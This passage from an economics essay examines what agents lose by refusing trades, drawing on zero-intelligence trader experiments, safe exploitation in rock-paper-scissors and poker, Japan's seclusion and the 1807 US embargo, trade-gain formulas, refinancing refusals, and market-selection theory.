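Ruth and Tom miss out on gains from trade partly because each is trying to get a good price. One experiment tested how well a market works when its traders have no strategy.

In the late 1980s, the economist Shyam Sunder taught a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students wrote programs to trade against one another. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that when the students asked him to enter a program too, he and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a one-line strategy. A seller asks for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random price between zero and what the item is worth to it. The program has no memory, doesn't learn and isn't designed to seek a profit, but it never proposes a price that would lose it money.

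In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) compared markets of these programs with markets of graduate business students. Each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers, who knew only their own values or costs. Any trader could announce a price at any time, and a sale went through as soon as a bid matched or exceeded an offer. Gode and Sunder ran five markets with different patterns of supply and demand.

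Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that the students and the random traders with a rule against losses each captured close to 99% of the possible gains from trade. Random traders without the rule captured less than 90%. Gode and Sunder were so surprised that they spent months looking for bugs in their software. They found many, but fixing them didn't change the results.

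These programs refuse only trades that would lose them money. That rule alone was enough for the market as a whole to capture almost all the gains, so even an agent with little negotiating skill would give up a lot by refusing every trade.

The programs also need repeated chances to trade. Suppose one seller has a cost of zero, one buyer has a value of $1, and each names a random price between the two. The buyer's price is higher than the seller's only half the time, so a single round captures 50% of the gains on average. A second round raises this to 75%, and five rounds raise it to 97%. In a larger market, a buyer who values the item less may get it first, but Sunder reports that repeated rounds still capture at least 81% of the gains on average.

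*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that the rule against losses is enough to make a market efficient only if traders can keep making new offers. This is a problem for an agent that protects itself by declining anything similar to an offer it has already turned down, because many good trades begin with a price that one side rejects.

Gode and Sunder credited the market's rules for the high efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the rule against losses is not a market rule. Gode and Sunder had called it a budget constraint, but a real buyer may have more money with her than the item is worth to her. The market's organizers don't know what it is worth to her, so only she can keep herself from overpaying. They also dispute the claim that prices settle down. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the typical spread of prices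 was about five times as wide among random traders as among people.

They seem to be right about the rule, and their objection makes the experiment more relevant to refusal, because it means the gains depended on how the traders chose which offers to decline.

But an agent with cyclic preferences can't follow the rule against losses. Each program starts with a fixed value for every unit, so it can check any price against that value. The dean's candidate has no such value for any of her contracts, because her preferences are cyclic. She doesn't see any of the dean's swaps as a loss, so the rule wouldn't stop her from making them. She could assign each contract a fixed dollar value and trade by those values, but then she would be adopting a consistent ranking, which refusing trades was supposed to make unnecessary.

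The experiment also measures the total gains of everyone in the market, which can stay high while one refuser does badly. Suppose Ruth won't sell Tom her bicycle, so he pays Ann $75 for hers, which Ann values at $65. Ruth forgoes $15, but Ann, a competing seller, gains $10 that she wouldn't otherwise have made. Tom is no worse off, so the market as a whole loses only $5.

### Playing safe in games

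In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each move at random with equal probability. A player who does this can't lose on average, however clever the opponent is, but also can't win on average, even against someone who always plays rock. Refusing all trades likewise fully prevents exploitation but gives up easy gains.

The obvious alternative is to always play paper, which wins every round until the opponent switches to scissors. Other strategies fall in between. The table shows the average result over 100 rounds at $1 a round.

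| Rock / paper / scissors | Against someone who always plays rock | Against the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | $0 | $0 |
| 30% / 40% / 30% | +$10 | −$10 |
| 33% / 43% / 23% | +$20 | −$10 |
| 33% / 67% / 0% | +$67 | −$33 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | +$100 | −$100 |

A player using the second strategy plays the equilibrium nine times out of ten and paper the tenth time. The third strategy replaces some scissors, which lose to rock, with paper, and wins twice as much for the same risk. After that, each extra dollar of winnings requires risking more. Going from the fourth strategy to the fifth adds $33 to the gain but $67 to the possible loss.

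In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if it can lose at most ε compared with a safe value. The third strategy is ε-safe with ε at 10 cents a round. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains one way to find such strategies, called the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent will follow a predicted pattern with some probability and will otherwise play the best reply to the player's strategy. The best strategy under that assumption is also the best ε-safe strategy against the predicted pattern, for some value of ε.

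A stricter player might refuse to risk anything. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe exploitation as taking advantage of an opponent's mistakes while still expecting at least the value of the game, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. A rock-paper-scissors player who held to that in every round could never leave the equilibrium, and so would win nothing on average. In poker, some mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand, lose money even to an equilibrium player. The paper extends safe exploitation to large games in which players know only an approximate equilibrium, using the worst result the player's own strategy could suffer as the safe value.

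Real opponents are usually harder to predict than one who always plays rock. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a method that keeps a set of strategies the opponent might be using and exploits the opponent only after enough observations. The method is safe with high probability, but not with certainty. The paper tests it on repeated rock-paper-scissors and then on a robot that learned to prepare for a human opponent's table-tennis serves.

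*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026) presents a method that checks each strategy before using it. The program starts with equilibrium play and counts how often the opponent takes each kind of action. When one of the opponent's habits clearly differs from equilibrium play, the program computes a response that exploits it. It then calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that response, and uses the response only if that amount is within a fixed budget. If the program has misread the opponent, it may miss some winnings, but its average loss can't exceed the budget.

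They tested it against 24 opponents with built-in flaws in Leduc hold'em, a version of poker small enough for a computer to check every possibility. The table gives results in chips per hand. The gains are averages over the last fifth of each 800-hand match.

| Strategy | Average gain | Most a perfect opponent could win |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Li and Huang's method, with a budget of 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |
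| Exploit the estimated flaws half the time, play the equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Exploit fully, knowing the opponent's strategy in advance | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The method wins about 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge could win. The half-and-half strategy wins slightly more but could lose nearly 14 times as much. As in rock-paper-scissors, the first gains add the least risk. Against one opponent who called too often, a restricted response based on knowledge of the opponent's strategy won 46% of the full gain with 6% of the risk.

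Li and Huang also tried an opponent that plays badly at first, waits for the program to start exploiting its mistakes, and then exploits the program in return. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 without the budget.

Most of the remaining loss comes from lack of evidence. Half of the 24 opponents made small errors everywhere but no glaring ones. The program found enough evidence to act against only one of those 12 after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, it won nothing from three opponents who would have lost at least 1.3 chips a hand to a perfect player, because the situations where they blundered were too rare.

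Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, points out that poker players who fold don't show their cards. Someone who studies only the hands that reach a showdown, where the remaining players reveal their cards, will never see a fold, so they can't tell whether an opponent is folding weak hands or strong ones, however many hands they watch.

In Guo's solution, the player deliberately plays some hands to a showdown, using only strategies that keep its worst possible average result above a fixed floor. Over a million hands against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, this raised the gain the player could guarantee from 0.485 to 0.692. Guo also proves that a player willing to risk a larger loss can safely reach the situation it wants to observe more often, and that this frequency rises fastest with the first small loss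 risked.

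## What has refusing to trade cost countries and people?

Hardly anyone refuses every trade, because few people can grow, make and mend everything they use. The closest real cases are countries that stopped dealing with foreigners and households that turned down good offers from their banks. Economists say that a country that trades with no other country is in autarky. Its people still trade with one another, so it loses only part of what an agent would lose by refusing every trade.

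The loss from refusing to trade is hard to measure because it requires comparing prices with and without trade, and countries usually have records of only one. Japan and the United States are exceptions. Japan opened to foreign trade in the 1850s and the United States embargoed it in 1807, both quickly enough that records survive from before and after the change.

### Japan behind closed borders

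In 1639 Japan's rulers, the Tokugawa clan, closed the country because they felt threatened by Japanese Christians and the Portuguese who supported them. They banned their subjects from travelling abroad and allowed only the Dutch and Chinese to trade, within tight limits. The Dutch could send one ship a year to Deshima, a tiny island in Nagasaki harbour. By the mid-1840s, Japan was exporting little more than one cent's worth of goods per person.

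An American naval squadron appeared in Tokyo harbour in 1853. Japan signed a treaty in 1858 that opened its ports in July 1859, and by the early 1870s its imports per person had grown about a hundredfold.

In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) asked how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–53, just before it opened to trade, to afford what it could have consumed with trade. They valued the goods Japan traded between 1868 and 1875 at the prices Japanese buyers had paid before the opening.

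As an invented example, suppose Japan sells silk abroad for $100 and spends the money on foreign cloth. If, before it traded, the silk was worth $80 at home and the cloth would have cost $130 there, Japan has gained up to $50. The gain may be smaller, because silk can get more expensive to produce as farmers produce more of it. Bernhofen and Brown think this made little difference, since silk and tea prices stabilized once producers had adjusted.

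They put the gain at about 0.22 ryō (a gold coin) per person per year. They estimate that average income in the early 1850s was between 2.4 and 4.1 ryō, so the gain was between 5.4% and 9.1% of national income. They conclude that it was at most 8 or 9%.

Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from woollen cloth and muskets, which Japan didn't produce. Bernhofen and Brown had to estimate what these goods would have cost in a closed Japan, using the high prices of the few that foreign traders had brought in, which reflected their rarity. Goods with a recorded domestic price account for only about a sixth of the gain. The estimate therefore depends heavily on its least certain prices, though it seems reasonable that a country without trade would lose most on goods it can't make.

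The estimate also leaves out what Japan might have learned from foreigners. Between the 1780s and 1840, new methods elsewhere cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn by three-quarters. Japanese workers still spun and wove by hand, and their ironworks used methods reminiscent of fifteenth-century Europe. Bernhofen and Brown chose years before Japan imported much foreign technology to isolate the gain from trading goods. They expect the long-run gains to be much larger but don't estimate them. In 1971, Richard Huber suggested that opening up might have raised real income by as much as 65%. But his period included years when Western technology was arriving, and he relied on city wages, which later research found had risen modestly at best.

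Refusing to trade may also have made it harder for Japan to keep refusing. The Japanese had learned from the Portuguese how to make guns, but their weapons hardly improved over the next two hundred years. When the Americans came, Japan was too weak to put up serious resistance. An open Japan might not have kept up with foreign militaries, but it would at least have known how strong they were.

The Tokugawa, however, closed the country to protect their position, and they may have cared more about that than about national income. The value an agent forgoes depends on its own preferences. The Tokugawa stayed in power until 1868, nine years after the ports opened. If seclusion helped them do that, they may have thought it worth losing 9% of national income, especially as their subjects bore most of the loss.

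### The American embargo

In December 1807, at President Thomas Jefferson's request, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in American ones. Britain and France were at war, and the British navy was stopping American ships, seizing cargoes and forcing sailors into its service. The embargo was meant to protect American ships and sailors and to put pressure on Britain. The first aim makes it unusually close to refusing all trades, since the government gave up honest trade to avoid thefts it couldn't prevent.

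Exports of American goods fell from $48.7 million in 1807 to $9.4 million in 1808. Imports for use at home fell less, from $85.1 million to $45.1 million, partly because Congress let ships abroad bring home foreign goods their owners had already bought. Domestic prices of export goods dropped 27%, as cotton, flour, tobacco and rice piled up with no foreign buyers. Import prices rose about a third.

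Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used these prices to calculate what the embargo cost. He took everything the country had bought and sold abroad in 1807, valued it at embargo prices, and subtracted whatever reduced the loss.

| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Imports of 1807, at embargo prices | 113.2 |
| Minus exports and shipping services of 1807, at embargo prices | −66.3 |
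| Minus tariffs still collected on goods that got in | −7.7 |
| Minus net transfers and borrowing from abroad | −1.5 |
| Minus savings from producing different goods | −2.3 |
| Minus savings from consuming different goods | −2.3 |
| Cost of the embargo | 33.1 |

The country lost 4.9% of its national income. Exports and shipping had earned about 13%, but the loss was smaller because farmers still had the flour they couldn't export, some trade continued, and some workers switched to making goods that the country had been importing.

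The last two savings in the table are mostly guesses, since few records of production survive and none of consumption. If nobody had adjusted, the cost would have been 5.5% of income. If people had adjusted as fully as Irwin thinks possible, it would have been 4.2%. He also had to assume that the price of shipping fell as much as the price of exports. An earlier draft of *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin 2001) put the cost at 8%, so these estimates are not reliable to a tenth of a percent.

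Irwin doesn't subtract the value of the ships and cargoes that the embargo saved from seizure. To justify the embargo purely as protection, those savings would have had to reach $33 million a year, more than a third of what exports and shipping had earned in 1807. This ignores the sailors' freedom, which is hard to price. The embargo failed to pressure Britain into changing its policy.

The loss was also easy to see, because any merchant could compare the price of cotton with the price a year earlier. People in New England began to talk of secession. The House of Representatives had approved the embargo by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. Congress repealed the embargo the next month, when it had been in force for about 14 months. In Japan, by contrast, nobody alive in 1850 could remember an open port, and most people had no way of knowing what they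 were missing.

### Working out the loss from trade statistics

Economists can't wait for governments to close their borders, so they usually estimate the loss from a model. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that several popular models of trade lead to the same formula, although they disagree about why countries trade and which firms do the exporting. If λ is the share of a country's spending that goes on its own goods, then ending all trade would reduce its real income by

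1 − λ^(1/ε).

Here ε is the trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch to home goods when imports become more expensive. If it is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of importing reduces spending on imports by about 5% relative to spending on home goods. (Arkolakis and colleagues write the elasticity as a negative number, so their version of the formula has a minus sign in the exponent.)

The formula adds up the small losses of real income a country suffers as importing becomes more expensive, until it imports nothing. If a country spends 7% of its money on imports and the cost of importing rises by 1%, it loses about 0.07% of its real income. An economist may not be able to observe the rise in cost directly, but she can see buyers switching to home goods. If she knows the elasticity, she can use the size of the switch to calculate the rise in cost, and then the lost income.

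In 2000, the United States spent about 93% of its money on its own goods. Ending trade would have cost it 1.4% of its income if the trade elasticity was 5, or 0.7% if it was 10. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Share spent on own goods | Loss if ε = 10 | Loss if ε = 5 | Loss if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 29.3% |

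A party therefore loses less by refusing if it already supplies most of its own needs and can easily replace the rest. Large countries tend to be in this position because they have many kinds of land, industry and worker. A single person is at the other extreme. Someone who buys 95% of what she uses would lose 45% of her real income if ε were 5, and 78% if it were 2. The formula wasn't designed for individuals, and it probably overestimates how well she could replace things she now buys, such as spectacles. But it suggests that the few per cent a large country would lose is a poor guide to what a small agent would lose.

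The formula is also useless for an agent that already refuses everything. Such an agent spends nothing on other people's goods, so λ is 1 and the calculated loss is zero, which only means that the agent has no trade left to lose. Japan in 1850 would have looked almost perfectly self-sufficient by this measure.

The embargo Irwin studied gives a rough check on the formula. Imports for home use equaled 12.5% of American income in 1807, so λ was about 87.5%. With an elasticity of 5, the formula puts the cost of a complete stop at 2.6% of income, about half the 4.9% that Irwin found for an incomplete one. Matching his figure would require an elasticity of about 2.7. One likely reason for the gap is that producers had only 14 months to adjust, and Irwin notes that they could have replaced many more imports over a longer period. An agent that suddenly starts refusing trades may therefore lose more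 in the first year than later, once it has learned to manage alone.

### The imports that are hard to replace

Ossa (2012), in *Why Trade Matters After All*, argues that the simple formula understates the loss because it uses one average elasticity for all goods. The average doesn't reflect that a country can get by without foreign biscuits but may not be able to run its factories without certain metals or chemicals.

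Suppose a country divides its spending equally between two industries and imports 7% of what it buys in each. Home goods are good substitutes for imports in the first industry, where the elasticity ε is 9, and poor substitutes in the second, where it is 1. The exponent in the simple formula for the loss is 1/ε, which averages 0.56 across the two industries and gives a loss of 4.0%. Using the average elasticity of 5 instead would make the exponent 0.2 and the loss 1.4%, which is too low because easy substitution in the first industry can't make up for difficult substitution in the second.

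Ossa estimated separate elasticities for 251 traded industries and applied them to the world's 49 largest economies in 2007, with all other countries grouped as a fiftieth. He also accounted for imported materials and parts that firms use in production. He reports his results as the rise in income from autarky to 2007 trade levels. In the median economy, the rise is 16.9% with a single elasticity and 55.9% with separate ones. The table instead shows some of his results as the share of its actual income each country would lose by ending trade.

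| Country | Share spent on own goods | Loss with one elasticity | Loss with separate elasticities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 64% | 37% | 83% |
| Germany | 81% | 15% | 29% |
| Japan | 92% | 7% | 18% |
| United States | 91% | 6% | 12% |
| Brazil | 93% | 5% | 9% |

The large, self-sufficient countries still lose least, but even they lose about twice the simple method's estimate. Japan loses more than the United States although it buys slightly less from abroad, so the loss depends on what a country imports as well as how much. Levchenko and Zhang reach a similar conclusion with different calculations. In their model, formulas that ignore differences between sectors understate the gains from trade by as much as two-thirds.

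An 83% loss of income for Belgium is hard to believe. The elasticities come from ordinary changes in trade, and Ossa has to assume they still hold when trade falls to zero, which nobody has observed in a modern economy. The results also depend on how finely he divides industries. When he groups traded goods into 28 industries instead of 251, the median gain falls from 55.9% to 35.2%. The direction of his correction is convincing, but its size is much less certain.

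His results are also far larger than the 5 to 9% that historians of Japan and the embargo have found. They could both be right, because a country in 1807 or 1859 imported cloth, sugar and tea, which it could mostly do without for a while, whereas a modern factory may stop for lack of one part.

Ossa finds that the most important tenth of industries accounts for about 90% of the gains from trade, on average, when he measures the gains in logarithms so that they add up across industries. If a cautious agent can identify the few things it badly needs from others, it can refuse most other offers and still keep most of the value. An agent that refuses everything loses essential goods, such as chemicals, along with less important ones, such as biscuits.

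### Letters from the bank

A household that throws away its junk mail follows one of the narrower rules, which is to refuse unsolicited offers. This usually costs nothing, but sometimes a discarded letter was worth thousands of dollars.

After the 2008 financial crisis, many American homeowners could have saved money by refinancing, which means replacing a mortgage with a new one on better terms. The government's Home Affordable Refinance Program was meant to help them do this. Johnson, Meier and Toubia (2015), in *Money Left on the Kitchen Table*, studied about 800,000 offers sent to borrowers who were already approved and would have paid nothing upfront. The new loan would have lowered their payments by an average of $204 a month, but more than half didn't refinance.

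The published version of the study, *What's the Catch?* (Johnson, Meier and Toubia, 2019), reports a survey that asked borrowers about a range of psychological factors that might explain their inaction. Only suspicion of the bank's motives was consistently related to whether they accepted. The researchers also ran three field experiments in which banks made their offers more enticing, but this didn't persuade more people to take part.

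In a research brief on the study, Columbia Business School puts the average loss among borrowers who didn't apply at $8,719. Like other economists, Keys, Pope and Pope (2016) found the same kind of inaction among American homeowners more generally. They attribute it partly to psychology and partly to a lack of information.

These borrowers had reason to be suspicious. They had just lived through a crisis that banks had helped to cause, and few companies write to their customers offering to take less money. But the bank stood to gain too, because borrowers with lower payments are less likely to default. A borrower who couldn't see how the bank would benefit might well assume it would be at their expense.

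Suppose a fraudulent offer would cost a household $20,000 and an honest one would save it $8,719. By the break-even formula, ignoring every such letter makes sense only if more than 30% of them are fraudulent. The household can also call the bank on a number it already has, which takes ten minutes and would expose most frauds.

The study can't show how many of these people saw the offer and turned it down even though it would have benefited them. Some may have intended to move house soon, and others may never have opened the envelope. The survey shows that suspicion and refusal went together, but some borrowers may have ignored the offer for another reason and become suspicious only when asked about it. Still, if suspicion plays a large part, a bank can't solve the problem just by offering more.

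Making an offer more generous can even make people less likely to accept it. In experiments reported in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (2024), the psychologists Andrew Vonasch, Reyhane Mofradidoost and Kurt Gray found that participants were sometimes less willing to take a job when the pay was surprisingly high, or a flight when the fare was surprisingly low. Participants seemed to reason that nobody gives money away for nothing, and they imagined a hidden drawback large enough to explain the offer.

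Unlike someone who refuses every trade, these people examined the offer closely. Their reasoning is often sound. A stranger selling a new bicycle for $10 has probably stolen it. But this reasoning leads them to refuse the offers that would help them most, while a trader who demands a margin refuses the least helpful ones.

The obvious remedy is for the person making the offer to explain how they would benefit. A bank might write to a borrower that it would rather collect smaller payments than repossess the house. But this won't persuade someone who refuses all unsolicited offers on principle, because they won't read the letter.

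### Why suspicious people stay suspicious

The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning argue that people often can't learn from experience how far to trust others, because they find out when someone they trusted cheats them, but not when someone they refused to trust would have treated them fairly.

*Why So Cynical?* (2010) tested this idea. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them with money in a game where that person could share the proceeds or keep everything. On the whole, participants greatly underestimated how often people would share. Some then learned how every person in the videos had behaved, including those they hadn't trusted, and became less cynical. Others learned only about the people they had trusted, as happens in ordinary life, and remained about as cynical as before.

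An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the learning is. Suppose a trader gains $10 from an honest stranger and loses $10 to a dishonest one. If 80% of strangers are honest, she would earn an average of $6 per trade. But she believes only 40% are honest, so she expects to lose an average of $2 and refuses. Refusing gives her no evidence that she is wrong, so she keeps forgoing an average of $6 per trade indefinitely.

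Another trader makes the opposite mistake, believing that 80% of strangers are honest when only 40% are. He accepts their deals, loses an average of $2 each time, and has probably noticed his mistake after a dozen. Too much trust tends to get corrected because trading produces evidence of how honest strangers are. A trader who refuses deals doesn't get that evidence. Even if traders are as likely to start out too trusting as too suspicious, the ones who remain wrong will mostly be too suspicious.

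The suspicious trader has a problem like that of a poker player who never sees the cards an opponent folds, and like the player, she can pay a little for information. Suppose she deals with ten strangers at a tenth of the usual stakes, so that each can gain or lose her only $1. Given her pessimism about strangers, she expects to lose $2 in total. If she is right about them, there is only about a 1% chance that eight or more of the ten will be honest. If eight are honest, she makes $6 and has good reason to change her mind.

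She learns less from a small trial if the strangers know they are being tested, because a competent swindler will behave perfectly over $1 to get at the $10. She might do better to ask other traders how these strangers have treated them, which is closer to what Fetchenhauer and Dunning did when they revealed everyone's behaviour. But an agent that refuses every trade won't run the trial, and it has no use for what other traders tell it.

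The results come from laboratory games with modest sums, where nobody could hire a lawyer or disappear with the money. The proportion of honest people is probably different among those who cold-call strangers to sell investments. But whatever that proportion is, the argument about feedback applies wherever people who refuse an offer never find out how it would have ended.

### Dealing only with people one knows

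Most people who distrust strangers still trade with relatives, old friends and the shop their parents used. The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied this compromise and argued that a committed relationship protects both sides from being cheated but also keeps them from finding better partners elsewhere. In his account, the main benefit of trusting people in general is that it frees someone to leave a safe relationship for a better one.

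How much someone loses this way depends on how much partners differ. Suppose a shopkeeper's possible suppliers are worth anything from $0 to $100 an order to her, with every value equally likely. If she sticks with the first one she meets, she averages $50 an order. If she tries four and keeps the best, she averages $80. Trying the three new ones might cost her $120 in late deliveries and bad debts, but the extra $30 an order would pay that back after four orders.

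She has little reason to look further if her first supplier happens to be worth $95, and none if all the suppliers are much the same. Yamagishi's point is therefore strongest where opportunities outside the circle are good and varied, and weakest where there are few alternatives, such as in a village with two shops.

The shopkeeper also has to know that better suppliers exist, and a closed circle makes this hard to discover. Before 1859, Japan bought its few foreign woollens from the Dutch and the Chinese, whom its rulers had dealt with for two centuries. Bernhofen and Brown report that around 1830 the Dutch were charging two and a half to nearly five times what similar cloth cost in Canton, China. The shogun's treasury, which handled the sales, then charged Japanese merchants roughly double. The merchants couldn't go to Canton to compare prices because leaving Japan was illegal.

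## Do markets drive out agents that do not trade?

Japan could stay closed for two centuries because no competitor could take its place. A firm or investor that turns down good offers usually has competitors who accept them, and economists have long argued that those competitors will end up with the business.

### Survival of the profitable

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that managers can't know which action will earn the most. He argued that economists don't need them to, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be.

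Friedman (1953) held that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. He therefore had to assume only that surviving firms behave as if they maximize profits, not that their managers actually do. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes a passage in which he wrote that natural selection helps to validate the assumption of profit maximization.

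Alchian had made a weaker claim, that a firm needs only to make some profit, not the maximum, and to do better than its actual competitors. He wrote, "The award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." If every shopkeeper in a town turns new suppliers away, competition among them won't drive any of them out for doing so.

Alchian also warned against treating a firm's long survival as proof that its policy is good. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Likewise, if enough firms start out with a bad policy, a few will last for generations by luck.

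Firms also copy whatever seems to have worked. Alchian thought that many business customs, such as conventional markups, began as imitations of somebody's success. A rule of refusing offers could spread this way too. If the firms that survived a wave of fraud were the ones that refused every offer, other firms might copy them and keep refusing long after the fraud had stopped.

### Ruined or merely outgrown

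An agent that refuses every offer neither gains nor loses money by trading, so its survival depends on the expenses it still has when it doesn't trade. A shop that turns away all its customers still owes rent and will close within months. Someone with $100 in a drawer who needs $2 a year will run out after 50 years. If she had accepted an investment that paid 3% a year, she could have spent $2 a year forever.

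An agent without running costs can't be ruined this way, but others can outgrow it. Suppose three agents start with $100 each. One accepts every good trade and grows by 3% a year, another refuses some good trades and grows by 2%, and the third refuses all trades and doesn't grow. The last two columns show the share of combined wealth each slower agent would have if it were alone with the fastest one.

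| Years | Wealth at 3% | Wealth at 2% | Share of the agent growing at 2% | Share of the agent that stays at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | $438 | $269 | 38% | 19% |
| 100 | $1,922 | $724 | 27% | 5% |
| 200 | $36,936 | $5,248 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 500 | $262 million | $2 million | 0.8% | 0.00004% |

After 100 years, the agent growing at 2% has only 27% of the pair's wealth, yet she is seven times as rich as when she started. Her share will eventually approach zero, although she gets richer every year. If the two agents were instead dividing a fixed $200, a 27% share would be worth $55, and she would have lost almost half of her money.

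Even in a growing economy, having a small share of the wealth can ruin an agent who has to buy something in limited supply. Suppose a workshop costs $50 at the start and its price rises in step with the fastest agent's wealth. The agent growing at 2% can afford one for only the first 71 years, and the agent whose wealth stays at $100 for only the first 23. Neither is at risk if she already owns a workshop that will last.

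Price changes can also favour less efficient firms. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. At fixed prices, profitable firms would grow and unprofitable ones would shrink. But as firms grow, they buy more inputs and sell more output, which changes the prices of both. Which firm earns most therefore depends on which firms are already large. The process may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

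Shares matter most when someone keeps only the best performer. A pension fund that tries out two managers for a year and keeps the better one will drop a manager who made 2% if the other made more, even though he lost nothing. A company that depends on outside investors is in a similar position, because they can move their money to a rival that earns more, but an agent that lives on its own money doesn't face this risk.

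### Good bets that are too large

An agent that refuses to bet can outlast one that accepts good bets but stakes too much on them. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bettor can stake any fraction of his wealth on heads at even odds.

| Share of wealth staked each time | Average gain per toss | Long-run growth per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
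| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin at the first tails |

The average gain overstates how well a typical bettor will do, because a few very lucky bettors raise the average. Someone who stakes 40% of his money on each toss, wins once and loses once has 84 cents left of every dollar. Over many tosses, he will almost certainly end up poorer than someone who refused to bet, even though the odds were in his favour. The Kelly rule is to stake the share that gives the fastest long-run growth, which here is 20%.

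Firms face a similar conflict between profit and survival. Blume and Easley's survey describes a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, in which owners decide how much of a firm's earnings to reinvest and how much to pay themselves. A firm that maximizes the expected value of those payments, with later payments counting for less, never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that wanted to last as long as possible would follow a different policy.

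### Whose wealth survives?

Later research made Alchian and Friedman's claims precise enough to prove or disprove, mostly as they apply to investors. Much of it assumes complete markets, in which traders can buy, for every possible outcome, a security that pays only if that outcome happens.

Blume and Easley first analysed such a market in 1992. In an invented example, rain and dry weather are equally likely each day, and traders divide all their savings daily between a rain security and a dry-weather security. A fixed pool of money goes to the holders of the security that matches the day's weather, in proportion to what they spent on it. Anna spends half of her savings on each security. Ben overestimates the chance of rain and spends 70% of his savings on the rain security.

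Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's by 50/70, and each dry day multiplies it by 50/30. One day of each therefore multiplies it by about 1.19. If they start with equal wealth and half of the next 100 days are rainy, Anna will end up with about 6,100 times as much as Ben.

That assumes they both save everything. If Anna saved only 90% of her wealth each day and Ben saved all of his, she would end up with about 16% as much as him, despite her better forecasts. Blume and Easley showed that a trader who saves at the highest rate and divides her savings in proportion to the true probabilities will eventually own everything. They also found that some rational traders don't follow this rule and can lose out to traders whose behaviour no rational preferences would explain.

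A trader who doesn't want to bet can copy the market as a whole. If 60% of all the money is on rain, she puts 60% of hers on rain and the rest against it, and gets back the same share of the pool whether or not it rains. As long as she saves as much as the others do, her share stays the same even when other traders win money from each other. Refusing to bet therefore doesn't drive her out of this market, though she could still lose her share by saving less than the others.

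In Alvaro Sandroni's (2000) model, traders choose how much to save. Their choice depends partly on their discount factor, the weight they give to consumption in the next period compared with consumption now. Sandroni assumed complete markets in which at least some traders have correct expectations. He found that among traders with the same discount factor, only those with correct expectations survive.

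Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to any Pareto-optimal allocation, one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In such allocations, survival depends only on traders' discount factors and beliefs, not on how much they dislike risk, provided that the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits. In other work, Blume and Easley showed that the survival conditions in these papers are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader can meet them and still fail to survive.

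Markets drive out traders with wrong beliefs because those traders sell what they don't expect to need. Ben is certain that about 70% of days will be rainy in the long run. He thinks a future where only half are rainy is impossible, so he sells Anna everything he would own in that future at a low price. If only half the days turn out to be rainy, Ben has nothing left.

If Ben had refused every trade, he would have kept his original income, such as ten sacks of grain a year from his own farm. The theorem wouldn't apply to him, because an economy generally isn't Pareto optimal if somebody refuses good trades. In the models, agents with wrong beliefs lose everything by trading freely, so these results give little support to the idea that markets drive out agents that refuse to trade.

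The results are also less reliable in incomplete markets, where traders can't buy a security for every outcome. In one of Blume and Easley's cases, optimists drive up the price of an asset, and traders with correct beliefs sensibly respond by consuming more now and saving less. They save so little that they eventually vanish, and the optimists survive.

### Traders who avoid uncertain bets

Elga's cautious agent, who judges each bet by its worst case, can also trade in these markets. Scott Condie (2008) studied traders like her alongside expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs. Beker (2016), in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, reports that cautious traders survive only if the true probabilities lie within the range they consider and they are fully insured, so that they can consume the same amount whatever happens.

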